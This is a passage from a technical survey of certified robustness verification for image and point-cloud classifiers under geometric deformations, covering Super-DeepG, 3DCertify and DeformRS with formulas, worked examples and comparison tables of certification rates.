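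Their results also include counterexamples, but some cannot be real deformed images. For a shear on the two-layer network, the version with single lines found a counterexample for 80% of the images and certified the other 20%, while the version with several lines certified 26%. If both used the same 50 images, at least three images had both a counterexample and a certificate.

Much of the improvement over DeepG came from the verifier. For rotation with shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images. Batten and colleagues certified 65% with single lines and 66% with two. Both results used the Venus verifier and additional limits on the pixel values.

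### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, keeps DeepG's three steps but removes the parts that run poorly on a graphics processor.

For the first step, Super-DeepG replaces the linear program with a direct formula. The best lower line must touch at least one of the sampled points, since otherwise one could raise it, so Super-DeepG tries each point as the point of contact. The points to its right determine the line's maximum slope, and those to its left determine the minimum.

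Within those limits, the best slope is the one that makes the line highest at the average of the sampled angles. This is the smallest allowed slope if the point of contact lies to the right of the average, and the largest if it lies to the left. In the example, the point at 0.02 allows slopes from 3 to 10, and choosing 3 gives the earlier line, 0.14 + 3θ. The paper prints the two cases the other way round. Code that followed the printed formula could produce looser lines, though the later correction would still make them sound.

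The correction also runs in a single pass. DeepG divides the range again and again and decides after each division where to look next. Super-DeepG cuts it into N equal pieces from the start. If R is the length of the range, a tolerance of ε requires

N ≥ L · R / (2ε).

In the example, this gives 7 × 0.1/0.02 = 35 pieces. A graphics processor can check all the pieces for all pixels at once. The pieces are used only to correct the lines, and the network verifier does not have to run on each one.

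For a deformation with two parameters, the best plane touches three sampled points, so the program tries every group of three. Ten samples give only 120 groups. In the experiments with rotations, using more than ten samples did not clearly improve the results.

Cohen and colleagues report that Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than DeepG. The largest speedup was for rotations up to 30° on MNIST, where DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. Both methods split the rotation range into 1° pieces and certified 98% of the images. However, DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU, so the speedup is due to the hardware as well as the new formulas.

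The measured speedup also depends on the settings. For rotations up to 10° on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues measured 2,389.70 seconds for DeepG and 7.58 seconds for Super-DeepG, a speedup of about 315 times, with a certification rate of 65% for both. Yang and colleagues had needed only 78.18 seconds to reach the same rate with DeepG over the same range, and Super-DeepG is about 10 times as fast as that.

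### A comparison on the same rotation

Certification rates from different papers can use different denominators. For rotations up to 30° on MNIST, DeepG certified 86 of 100 images, and the network classified 98 of the 100 correctly. Balunović and colleagues report this result as 87.8%, the share of correctly classified images, while Yang and colleagues report it as 86%, the share of all images. The difference is much larger on CIFAR-10, where 65 certified images are 87.8% of the 74 classified correctly but 65% of all 100.

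The next table covers rotations up to 30° on MNIST, with shares calculated over all tested images. "PGD" is the network that Balunović and colleagues trained, tested on 100 images, and "CGT" is the network trained with FGV, tested on 10,000. Both networks have the same architecture. The time for piecewise linear bounds comes from Batten and colleagues, and all the other times from Cohen and colleagues.

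| Method | Network | Size of pieces | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | PGD | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
| DeepG | PGD | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| Piecewise linear bounds | PGD | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| FGV | PGD | 0.0025° | 70% | 2.81 |
| Super-DeepG, 10 samples | PGD | 6° | 86% | 0.13 |
| Super-DeepG, 10 samples | PGD | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |
| FGV | CGT | 0.25° | 94.2% | 0.0020 |
| Super-DeepG | CGT | 2° | 94.3% | 0.17 |

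Super-DeepG is no more precise than DeepG when the pieces are the same size. The rise from 86% to 98% comes entirely from using smaller pieces, which is practical because Super-DeepG is faster. With 1° pieces, both programs certify every image that the network classifies correctly, so the ones that DeepG could not certify with 6° pieces were robust.

Piecewise linear bounds are the most precise method when the parameter range is split into 6° pieces. But splitting the range into smaller pieces and using single linear bounds gives a better result in far less time, at least when there is only one parameter.

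FGV is by far the fastest method on the network trained for it. On the PGD network, its certified rate stays at 70% even with pieces ten times smaller. On CIFAR-10, for rotations up to 10°, its rate stops at 23%, while Super-DeepG reaches 65%. Rounding error may explain these limits, because in exact arithmetic, small enough pieces should certify every robust image. The smallest pieces on CIFAR-10 were two millionths of a degree. Over such a piece, even a corner pixel's source point moves less than a millionth of a pixel, which is about the limit of single precision.

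### TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 categories. Yang and colleagues were the first to certify geometric robustness on it. Cohen and colleagues later used a more accurate network from the 2024 verification competition. This network had not been trained specifically for geometric deformations. The table compares it with the best CGT network, a wide ResNet.

| Deformation, up to | CGT network: accuracy | CGT network: certified with FGV | Competition network: accuracy | Competition network: certified with Super-DeepG |
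|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear by 2% | 35.5% | 25.7% | 59% | 48% |
| Scaling by 2% | 33.1% | 21.3% | 59% | 36% |
| Rotation by 5° | 32.2% | 17.4% | 59% | 18% |

The figures for the competition network come from only 100 images, so the small difference for rotation is not meaningful, but the differences for shear and scaling are too large to be chance. Those differences are mainly due to the network, since FGV also certified 47% and 35% on it. FGV took two to three times as long as Super-DeepG, and for rotation it reached 10% before it ran out of memory.

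Yang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that training a network for certification and using a fast, less precise verifier is more effective than using a precise verifier on a network without such training. This no longer holds for shear and scaling on TinyImageNet or for rotation on MNIST.

Even so, for rotations of up to 5°, Super-DeepG certified only 18 of the 59 photographs that the network classified correctly. The other 41 remain undecided.

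### From runways to camera movements

Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that recognise a runway while an aircraft is landing. Super-DeepG so far handles only classification, and their next step is object detection, in which a network must also locate the runway in the image.

A real camera also moves in three dimensions, which changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* derives a formula that links the camera's position and angle to each pixel's colour. It then bounds the colour with linear expressions and a Lipschitz constant, much as DeepG does. In a case study, a runway classifier was vulnerable to such movements.

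*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) instead searches for the worst combination of transformations without looking inside the network, so its method can be used on large ImageNet classifiers.

### Deforming first and rotating afterwards

Each method in this section covers only the transformations it is built for. A certificate for rotations up to 30° does not cover a digit rotated by 10° whose strokes are also distorted by a tenth of a pixel. Ruoss and colleagues propose covering such cases by combining their pixel intervals with DeepG. The image would undergo a small free deformation and then a larger rotation.

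Each pixel of the deformed picture has a lowest and highest possible value. Because interpolation weights are never negative, the rotated picture is darkest when every pixel has its lowest value and brightest when every pixel has its highest. DeepG could therefore fit its lower lines to the darkest picture and its upper lines to the brightest.

Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces would make the lines follow the rotation more closely, but it would not narrow the pixel intervals, which would stay wide near the edges of strokes however small the pieces were. To benefit from a flow limit on the deformation, the verifier would again need the displacement variables and flow constraints as well as the angle.

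## Twisted and tapered point clouds: 3DCertify

A laser scanner on a car records an object as a point cloud, a list of (x, y, z) positions on the object's surface. Deforming the object means adding a displacement vector to each position. The vector points from the old position to the new one, the reverse of the convention for images. The network receives the new coordinates directly, so no interpolation onto a pixel grid is needed.

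If the only limit is that each coordinate may change by up to δ, the set of possible point clouds is exactly a box. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on deformations in which a few parameters move all the points together. Its program, 3DCertify, was the first verifier for such deformations of point clouds.

### Shearing, tapering and twisting

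All three deformations leave the height z of a point unchanged and move it horizontally.

| Deformation | New x | New y |
|---|---|---|
| Shear | x + θ₁z | y + θ₂z |
| Taper | (1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z) · x | (1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z) · y |
| Twist | x cos(θz) − y sin(θz) | x sin(θz) + y cos(θz) |

Shearing makes the object lean, like a stack of cards pushed sideways. Tapering widens it at one end and narrows it at the other. Twisting rotates each horizontal slice by an angle proportional to its height.

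Lorenz and colleagues first centre each object and scale it to fit in a sphere of radius 1. If two points in this sphere are a distance d apart, a twist by θ radians gives them displacements that differ by at most |θ|d. For a twist of 20°, this bound is 0.35d. The same bound holds for a taper with ½θ₁² + θ₂ in place of θ, and for a shear with √(θ₁² + θ₂²). The parameters therefore limit the slope of the displacement field, much as γ does for images.

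### A line and a remainder

A verifier such as DeepPoly needs bounds on each coordinate that are linear in the parameters. 3DCertify gets them from a first-order Taylor polynomial, the straight line that touches a curve at one point and has the same slope there. If f(θ) is a coordinate of the deformed point and t is the middle of the parameter range, then

f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t) · f′(t) + R, with R = ½(θ − t)² · f″(ξ)

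for some unknown ξ between t and θ. The remainder R is the error of the straight line. The program replaces θ and ξ with their whole ranges and uses interval arithmetic to find a lowest and a highest possible value of R. Adding these two numbers to the line gives a lower and an upper bound that hold for every θ in the range.

Take the point (0.6, 0, 0.5) and a twist of up to 0.4 radians, or about 23°, in either direction. The new coordinates are

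x′ = 0.6 cos(0.5θ) and y′ = 0.6 sin(0.5θ).

At t = 0, x′ is 0.6 with slope 0, and y′ is 0 with slope 0.3. The second derivatives are −0.15 cos(0.5ξ) and −0.15 sin(0.5ξ). Since θ² is at most 0.16, the remainder for x′ lies between −0.012 and 0. The sine is at most 0.199 in absolute value, so the remainder for y′ lies between −0.0024 and 0.0024. The bounds are

0.588 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.6 and 0.3θ − 0.0024 ≤ y′ ≤ 0.3θ + 0.0024.

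The true error of the line for y′ never exceeds 0.0008. Interval arithmetic gives an error bound three times as large because it treats θ and ξ as independent.

A plain interval for y′ runs from −0.119 to 0.119, about 50 times as wide as the gap between the two lines. As in the DeepG example, adding the bounds for opposite points cancels the angle, so the y-coordinates of this point and (−0.6, 0, 0.5) add up to at most 0.0048. Plain intervals allow a sum of up to 0.238.

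Shearing has no remainder because x + θ₁z is linear in θ₁, so both bounds equal the true coordinate. A taper is linear in θ₂ but not in θ₁, and its remainder for x′ is ½zx(θ₁ − t₁)². This remainder arises only because of how the taper is parameterized. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) describes a taper by the single factor 1 + θz, which is linear in θ and would leave no remainder.

When there are several parameters, R includes a term for every pair of them. The chain rule gives the derivatives when one deformation follows another, such as a twist after a rotation.

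The straight line is useful only when the range is small. For a rotation of up to 90° either way, Lorenz and colleagues calculate that the remainder for the point (1, 1, 1) lies between −2.47 and 1.23 in both horizontal coordinates. These bounds are useless because the point is never more than 1.41 from the axis. For a range 2° wide, the remainder for any point in the unit sphere is at most about 0.0002.

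### The maximum over all points

The experiments use PointNet, a standard network for point clouds. It passes each point separately through the same five layers, which produce 1,024 numbers per point. Max pooling then takes the maximum of each number over all points, so the order of the points does not affect the output. Three more layers turn the 1,024 maxima into a label.

DeepPoly's upper bound for a maximum is a constant, the highest value any input can reach, which discards the connection between the maximum and the twist angle. 3DCertify keeps part of that connection. If one input is always the largest, the maximum equals that input. Otherwise, 3DCertify computes the smallest flat-sided shape that contains all the cases and uses one of the shape's upper faces as the bound.

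In an example from the paper, x₁ lies between −1 and 0.25, and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's upper bound for the larger of the two is 1, and the new bound is 0.25 + 0.75x₂. The new bound is never below x₁, because x₁ is at most 0.25 and x₂ is at least 0, and never below x₂, because x₂ is at most 1. At x₂ = 0, the new bound is 0.25 instead of 1.

The time to compute these shapes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The program therefore takes maxima over groups of up to ten inputs, then over the results, and so on. Groups of 4, 8 and 12 gave the same certification rate, so small groups seem to lose little.

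The new bound helps more with larger point clouds. For rotations of up to 3° about the vertical axis, the rate rose from 91.3% to 93.5% with 64 points and from 51.1% to 66.7% with 256. Even with the new bound, it was only 37.1% with 1,024 points.

### Certification rates

Lorenz and colleagues used 100 test objects from ModelNet40, a collection of shapes in 40 categories such as tables and airplanes. Most experiments used 64 points per object. They counted only objects the network classified correctly. The published rates for 64 points are consistent with 92 such objects.

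The next table compares the Taylor bounds with those from DeepG3D, Lorenz and colleagues' extension of DeepG to three dimensions. DeepG3D fits its planes by sampling and optimisation. The times cover computing the linear bounds but not analysing the network. Lorenz and colleagues give the twist ranges without a unit, but Chu and colleagues read them as degrees.

| Deformation, up to | Certified, Taylor | Certified, DeepG3D | Time, Taylor | Time, DeepG3D |
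|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear 0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 0.07 ms | 230 ms |
| Shear 0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.07 ms | 228 ms |
| Taper 0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.46 ms | 232 ms |
| Taper 0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0.47 ms | 232 ms |
| Twist 10° | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.70 ms | 209 ms |
| Twist 20° | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.64 ms | 211 ms |
| Twist 20° and rotation 1° | 7.6% | 16.3% | 3.21 ms | 515 ms |
| Twist 20°, taper 0.2 and rotation 1° | 5.4% | 5.4% | 65 ms | 65,447 ms |

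For single deformations, the faster Taylor bounds certify no fewer objects than DeepG3D. The largest gap is for the twist combined with a rotation, where the Taylor bounds certify 7 objects and DeepG3D certifies 15.

Lorenz and colleagues suggested real-time uses because the Taylor bounds are fast to compute. But the network verifier was far slower, taking 56 to 119 seconds for a single rotation range on a cloud of 64 points, depending on the group size.

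Lorenz and colleagues compared their method with plain intervals only for rotations. The table shows their results with each angle's range split into 2° pieces.

| Rotation, up to | Plain intervals | Taylor bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60° about the vertical axis | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| 10° about each of two axes | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| 5° about each of three axes | 0.0% | 58.7% |

3DCertify also reports results for part segmentation, in which the network labels every point, for example as part of a wing or a chair leg. For rotations of up to 10° about the vertical axis, 95.6% of the correctly labelled points provably kept their label, compared with 32.2% using plain intervals.

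### Where the certificates are lost

The bounds for a shear are exact, so the 29.3% of objects without a certificate at 0.03 are either not robust, or robust but the network verifier fails to prove it.

Rotations about three axes show how many robust objects the verifier can fail to certify. Without splitting the range, 3DCertify certified only 8 of the 92 objects for rotations of up to 1.5°. With the range split into 2° pieces, it certified 54 for rotations of up to 5°, which include all those up to 1.5°. At least 46 objects were therefore robust to rotations of up to 1.5° but were not certified in the unsplit run. DeepG3D also certified only 8, so better planes at the input would probably not have helped.

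Covering rotations of up to 5° either way about three axes takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 pieces. A twist has one parameter, so 20 runs on pieces of 2° would cover the range from −20° to 20°. Lorenz and colleagues report no such test, so the 23.9% rate may greatly understate how many objects are robust to a twist.

Chu and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 83.8% of all tested objects for the same twist range, compared with the 20.3% they reported for 3DCertify. Their guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and applies to a classifier that averages over random twists. They also trained the underlying network on deformed objects, so the gap does not reflect the difference in proof methods alone.

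Training with interval bounds can also make deterministic proofs easier. Lorenz and colleagues let every point move independently by up to 0.01 along each axis. For clouds of 64 points, they could certify no objects on a normally trained network but 91.4% on one trained with interval bounds, though accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. For clouds of 2,048 points, the same training gave a certification rate of 94.9% and an accuracy of 77.4%. They do not report certification rates for twists or tapers with this training.

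### Later work

These experiments use PointNet without its alignment networks, which compute a matrix from the point cloud and multiply the coordinates by it. Lorenz and colleagues left them out because linear bounds work poorly for such multiplications, although the alignment improves accuracy. *3DVerifier* verifies the complete PointNet, including the multiplication layers, and is designed to be faster on large networks.

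MaxLin, a program by Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaces 3DCertify's max-pooling bound with a direct formula. If input i can reach the highest value, uᵢ, and the next highest limit is uⱼ, the upper bound is usually

uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lowest value of input i. In the example with two inputs, this gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂ again, without constructing any shape. On a PointNet with 64 points that may each move by up to 0.005 along every axis, MaxLin certified 47.7% of the objects in 37 seconds each, compared with 40.7% in 96 seconds for 3DCertify. With 256 points, both certified only 4.5%. MaxLin can also take 3DCertify's bounds for twists and tapers as input, but its published tests on point clouds cover only independent movements.

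Other certified defences cover changes other than twisting and tapering. *PointCert* (2023) gives deterministic guarantees against an attacker who adds, deletes or modifies points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) limits how far each point may move but doesn't require neighbouring points to move together. Its classifier divides the cloud into overlapping groups and takes a majority vote. No deterministic result since 2024 appears to improve on the 2021 rates for twisted or tapered clouds.

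### Kinks and curves

The Taylor method needs a second derivative, which a rotated image lacks at its kinks, so DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant instead. Shrinking the parameter range also affects point clouds and images differently.

The table compares the x-coordinate of the twisted point with the pixel from the DeepG example, whose colour formed a lopsided V. Each entry is the gap between the upper and lower lines, excluding DeepG's small tolerance.

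| Parameter range | Twisted point, initially ±0.4 radians | Rotated pixel, initially ±0.05 radians |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.012 | 0.35 |
| Half | 0.003 | 0.175 |
| A quarter | 0.00075 | 0.0875 |

Halving the range divides the gap by four for the twisted point, but only by two for the pixel if the kink stays in the middle of the range. On a piece without a kink, halving divides the pixel's gap by four as well. But with hundreds of pixels, most pieces contain a kink for at least one pixel.

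The deformation has to be smooth in its parameter θ, but it need not be smooth across the object. If every point moves a distance θ in its own random direction, neighbouring points separate and the surface becomes ragged, but every coordinate is linear in θ, so the Taylor bounds are exact. With images, the same gradual movement would still produce kinks in the pixel values as θ changes, because the colours have to be interpolated from a grid of pixels.

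## DeformRS: certifying displacement fields by random sampling

Deterministic verifiers pass bounds through every layer of a network, which becomes too slow or too imprecise for large networks. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network many times. It averages the network's outputs over random perturbations of the input and certifies the new classifier this produces. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to displacement fields.

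### Averaging over random fields

Suppose the network f gives each label a probability. For a picture x and a displacement field τ, the smoothed classifier is

g(τ) = average of f(x deformed by τ + ε),

where ε is a random field with independent noise in every coordinate of every pixel's vector. The classifier chooses the label with the highest average. Let p_A be that average when τ = 0, and p_B the next highest. Alfarra and colleagues prove that the label stays the same for every field with

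- ‖τ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ;
- ‖τ‖₁ ≤ λ · (p_A − p_B), if the noise is uniform between −λ and λ.

These norms depend on the displacement of every pixel, while T₁, T₂ and T∞ depend only on the pixel that moves farthest. ‖τ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinates, and ‖τ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

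For example, let σ be 1.4 pixels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, the Gaussian radius is 0.7 × (1.282 + 1.645), about 2.05 pixels. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation has λ = 2.42. Its radius is 2.42 × 0.85, about 2.06, but in the much stricter ℓ₁ norm. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 image moves the same distance along one axis, the Gaussian certificate covers distances up to 0.073 pixels and the uniform certificate covers distances up to 0.0026 pixels.

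### Why averaging gives a guarantee

The proof bounds how much the averages can change with τ. With uniform noise, each coordinate ranges over a window of width 2λ. Moving the window by a small distance h removes a strip of width h at one end and adds one at the other. Because f is always between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most h/(2λ). Across all coordinates, p_A can fall by at most ‖τ‖₁/(2λ), and p_B can rise by at most the same amount. The two therefore cannot meet until ‖τ‖₁ reaches λ(p_A − p_B).

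Alfarra and colleagues show that, with Gaussian noise, the average falls fastest when f is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and τ points straight at the boundary. At distance d from the boundary, the average is Φ(d/σ), so a step of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ. Φ⁻¹(p_B) can rise by at most the same amount, and the two bounds together give the formula above.

The argument treats the interpolation and the network as a single function of the sampling positions, so it needs no planes for the pixel colours or bounds for the ReLUs, and it works for any architecture.

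### What sampling adds

Nobody can compute the averages exactly, so Alfarra and colleagues use 100 random fields to guess the label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound for p_A. The chance that this bound is too high is at most 0.001 per image, so we would expect at most about ten faulty certificates in a test on 10,000 images. If 95,000 of the 100,000 samples give the chosen label, the bound is about 0.948.

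The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the bound for p_A is 0.99993, and setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives a radius of 3.81σ.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all trained on randomly deformed images. Certification took about 9 seconds per image for free fields on CIFAR-10.

### Results for free fields

The table gives the certified accuracy for unstructured fields at several radii in pixels. The noise is in units of half the image width, so 0.1 means 1.4 pixels on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10.

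| Noise σ | MNIST, radius 2 | MNIST, radius 5 | CIFAR-10, radius 2 | CIFAR-10, radius 5 | CIFAR-10, radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.18% | 31.02% | 69.48% | 46.90% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 69.04% | 26.22% | 63.01% | 51.13% | 29.29% |
| 0.3 | 16.96% | 6.79% | 59.09% | 50.02% | 35.55% |
| 0.9 | 10.46% | 8.20% | 49.69% | 46.80% | 41.83% |

Alfarra and colleagues give 90% for MNIST and 60% for CIFAR-10 at radius 2 in their text, but their table gives 69.48% for CIFAR-10.

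More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, since every pixel takes its colour from a different random place. On MNIST, accuracy is close to chance once σ reaches 0.9. On CIFAR-10 it stays near 50% at that noise level, even though the sampling points are scattered over most of the picture. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that colours help the network tell the CIFAR-10 images apart. A photograph of a ship is still mostly blue after scrambling, a cue that the grey MNIST digits lack.

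### What a radius of 2 allows

The ℓ₂ norm adds up the movement of all pixels, so a radius of 2 pixels can be stricter than a displacement limit of 0.5 when many pixels move. The next table gives the norm of several fields on a 28 by 28 image, ignoring borders.

| Field | ‖τ‖₂ in pixels |
|---|---|
| One pixel moves by 2 pixels | 2 |
| A 4 by 4 patch moves by 0.5 pixel | 2 |
| The whole image moves by 0.07 pixel | 2 |
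| Every pixel moves by 0.5 along both axes | 19.8 |
| Rotation by 5° | 27.9 |
| Translation by 2 pixels | 56 |

A certificate of radius 2 therefore covers all fields with a T∞ limit of 0.05, but covering a limit of 0.5 requires a radius of 19.8.

Alfarra and colleagues make a similar comparison. They say the norm of a 2-pixel translation is at most √(2MN) for an M by N image, or about 40 for MNIST. The exact value is 2√(MN), or 56; their formula gives the norm of a √2-pixel translation. Both numbers are far above 2, and they conclude that free-field certificates cover only imperceptible deformations.

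On MNIST, covering δ = 0.3 under T∞ requires a radius of 11.9, but DeformRS certifies no more than about 5% of the digits even at the smaller radius of 10, at any noise level. The deterministic methods certified most digits at δ = 0.3.

The CIFAR-10 results are better than that conclusion suggests. With σ = 0.9, the average certified radius is 14.61 pixels and the largest possible one is about 55. Only 41.83% of the images reach radius 10, so these figures imply that at least 16% of all test images have a radius of 18.1 or more, which is enough for every field with δ = 0.4 under T∞. If certified accuracy falls steadily beyond radius 10, the share is about a third. The estimates for the deterministic CIFAR-10 networks were 16% to 24%, but the smoothed classifier's guarantee is for a different kind of attack.

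### Fields with a few parameters

The other version of DeformRS adds noise to the parameters of a family of fields instead of to every pixel. The same formulas apply, with the change in the parameters in place of τ, so it certifies rotations up to an angle of λ(p_A − p_B). Certified accuracy was 96.85% on MNIST for rotations up to 30°, and 91.82% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet for rotations up to 10°.

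Alfarra and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 result with 87.8% for DeepG. That figure is a percentage of correctly classified images only, so the gap is larger than their table shows. The networks and the guarantees also differ.

An affine field has six parameters and displaces the point (n, m) by (an + bm + e, cn + dm + f). This form includes every combination of rotation, scaling, shear and translation. Neighbouring vectors differ by (a, c) along one axis and (b, d) along the other, so the flow is the largest of |a|, |b|, |c| and |d|. A certificate limits the ℓ₂ norm of all six parameters, and if that limit is r, the flow is at most r.

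To certify a combination of deformations, one finds the largest norm it can have and checks that the certified radius is at least that large. For rotations of up to 2° with a shear of up to 2%, the largest norm is 0.0651, and 91.28% of the CIFAR-10 images had at least that certified radius. Rotations of up to 10° with scaling of up to 20% and translations of about 4 or 5 pixels need a radius of 0.503, at which certified accuracy was 79.78% on MNIST and 50.41% on CIFAR-10. Verifiers that split parameter ranges would have to divide all four ranges at once, whereas DeformRS needs no additional samples.

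**Cosine fields.** Alfarra and colleagues also build fields from the lowest-frequency waves of the discrete cosine transform, which writes a signal as a sum of cosine waves. They keep a 2 by 2 block of waves for each direction of movement, which gives eight parameters. One wave in each block is constant and produces a translation. The others complete at most half a cycle along either axis, so the field can only bend the image smoothly.

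On an image 28 pixels wide, neighbouring values of such a wave differ by at most 0.112 times its height. A wave that moves pixels by up to 1 pixel therefore has a flow of at most about 0.11, so no separate limit is needed. But the certificate does not cover the many other fields within that flow limit that no combination of eight waves can produce.

At radius 0.2, the published table gives a certified accuracy of 91.66% on MNIST and 69.47% on CIFAR-10, although the text reports 80% for CIFAR-10. This radius is hard to convert into pixels because Alfarra and colleagues do not clearly state how they scale the waves. On MNIST, it means a displacement of up to 2.8 pixels if each wave has height 1 in their image coordinates, but a root mean square displacement of only 0.1 pixel if the transform preserves the norm of the field.

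### The original picture and the received one

In the theorem, the attacker chooses τ, the defender adds ε, and the program deforms the original picture once with τ + ε. A deployed system receives a picture that the attacker has already deformed and can only deform it again, which gives a different result for two reasons.

The first is interpolation. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting it by half a pixel gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, and shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The two displacements sum to 0, but the picture has changed by 0.61 in the ℓ₂ norm. No displacement field can restore the white pixel, because interpolation only averages the remaining pixel values.

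The other reason is that applying two displacement fields in turn generally differs from applying their sum. Suppose the attacker moves only pixel 5's sampling point, one pixel to the right, and the noise for that pixel is also one pixel to the right. The theorem uses the original colour at position 7. The deployed system reads pixel 6 of the received picture, which the attacker has not changed, so it gets the original colour at position 6. Interpolation does not cause this difference, since every step is a whole pixel.

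Successive translations add up, as do successive rotations, apart from the effects of interpolation and lost borders. Scaling factors multiply, so an attacker's factor of 1.2 followed by the defender's factor of 1.1 gives 1.32, whereas DeformRS adds the noise of 0.1 to 1.2 and uses 1.3.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is more relaxed, but argue that it is still useful where an attacker controls the parameters of a simulator or a generative model. The theorem applies exactly only if the defender can also request new pictures with noise added to those parameters.

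### Two ways to handle interpolation error

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, smooth the classifier twice. The outer average is over random angles, as in DeformRS. For each angle, an inner average is over random noise in the pixel colours. The interpolation error is the difference between rotating a picture by γ and then by β, and rotating it once by β + γ. If this error has ℓ₂ norm at most E, and the inner classifier is robust to colour changes of norm up to E, the outer guarantee also holds for pictures that the classifier receives already rotated.

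Finding E is the difficult part. One version estimates it from training images. On MNIST, E = 0.45 was large enough for at least 99% of images, and the method could certify that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated digits had the same label as their originals and that this label was correct. A stricter version works backwards from the received image and computes a range of values for each pixel that covers every possible original. In one example, with a rotation between 23° and 26°, it narrows an original pixel's value to between 0.73 and 1.

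The double average is expensive. With 200 angles and 10,000 colour samples for each, one digit takes 2 million network evaluations.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, avoid repeated rotation altogether. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once with another parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable, and so are translations by whole pixels with mirrored borders. They smooth directly over the parameters of these transformations. Rotation is not resolvable, since two rotations by 15° do not give quite the same picture as one by 30°, so for rotation they smooth only over colours:

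1. Rotate the original picture to a series of closely spaced angles.
2. Compute the smoothed classifier's ℓ₂ radius at each of these pictures, and let R be the smallest.
3. Prove that the picture at every angle in between is less than R away from one of them.

If all the pictures in the series get the same label, so does every rotated picture in the range. The proof in step 3 compares pictures on a much finer grid of angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps, much as DeepG does. It doesn't require running the network on the pictures in the finer grid.

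The table compares certified accuracy for rotations. The figures for Fischer and colleagues come from a version that estimates E separately for each test image.

| Method | MNIST, 30° | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 90% | 37% | 22% | 16%, random attacks only |
| Li and colleagues | at least 97.4% | 70.6% | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 96.9% | 91.8% | 88.8% | 34.8% |

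The MNIST figure for TSS covers rotations up to 50°, which include those up to 30°. DeformRS has the highest figures on CIFAR-10, but these do not show that it would be more reliable on received pictures, because they do not account for interpolation error and the three methods use different networks and training.

Even a TSS certificate starts from a known original image, as do deterministic certificates, including those from Super-DeepG, in which Cohen and colleagues apply one interpolated transformation to that image. These certificates show how well a classifier withstands deformations of test images. When a deployed system receives an already deformed picture, certifying all deformations of that picture may not help, because the original may not be among them.

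### Could DeformRS cover received pictures?

For rotations, one could add the inner average over colours that Fischer and colleagues use, or accept the interpolation error and treat the method as a heuristic. Fischer and colleagues tested such a heuristic, with Gaussian noise on the angle, against the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30° for each image. Smoothing raised accuracy under this attack from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. For translations of up to 4 pixels on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 3% to only 53%.

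Free fields are harder because the inner average would have to absorb both the interpolation error and the difference between applying two fields in turn and applying their sum. The TSS approach would need a grid over 1,568 displacement coordinates. A simpler option would be to smooth only over colours and use the exact pixel intervals to bound the ℓ₂ change that any allowed field can cause. For the single white dot with δ = 0.5 under T∞, this change is at most 1.35. A whole digit has many more edge pixels, so the bound would be much larger, and probably too large for colour smoothing to certify.

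### A certified label can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is correct or that the input is unaltered, and an adversarial example can itself be certified. They add that attackers can use published certificates to narrow their search.

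The objection about wrong labels applies to deployed systems, not to tests with known labels, where certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. Even in such tests, a large radius is not always desirable. With noise over the full circle, DeformRS certifies 87.52% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 150°. Sixes and nines make up just under 20% of the test digits, so at least 7% of all test images are sixes or nines that keep their label when they are almost upside down. A person would read many of them as the other digit.

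### Smoothing research since DeformRS

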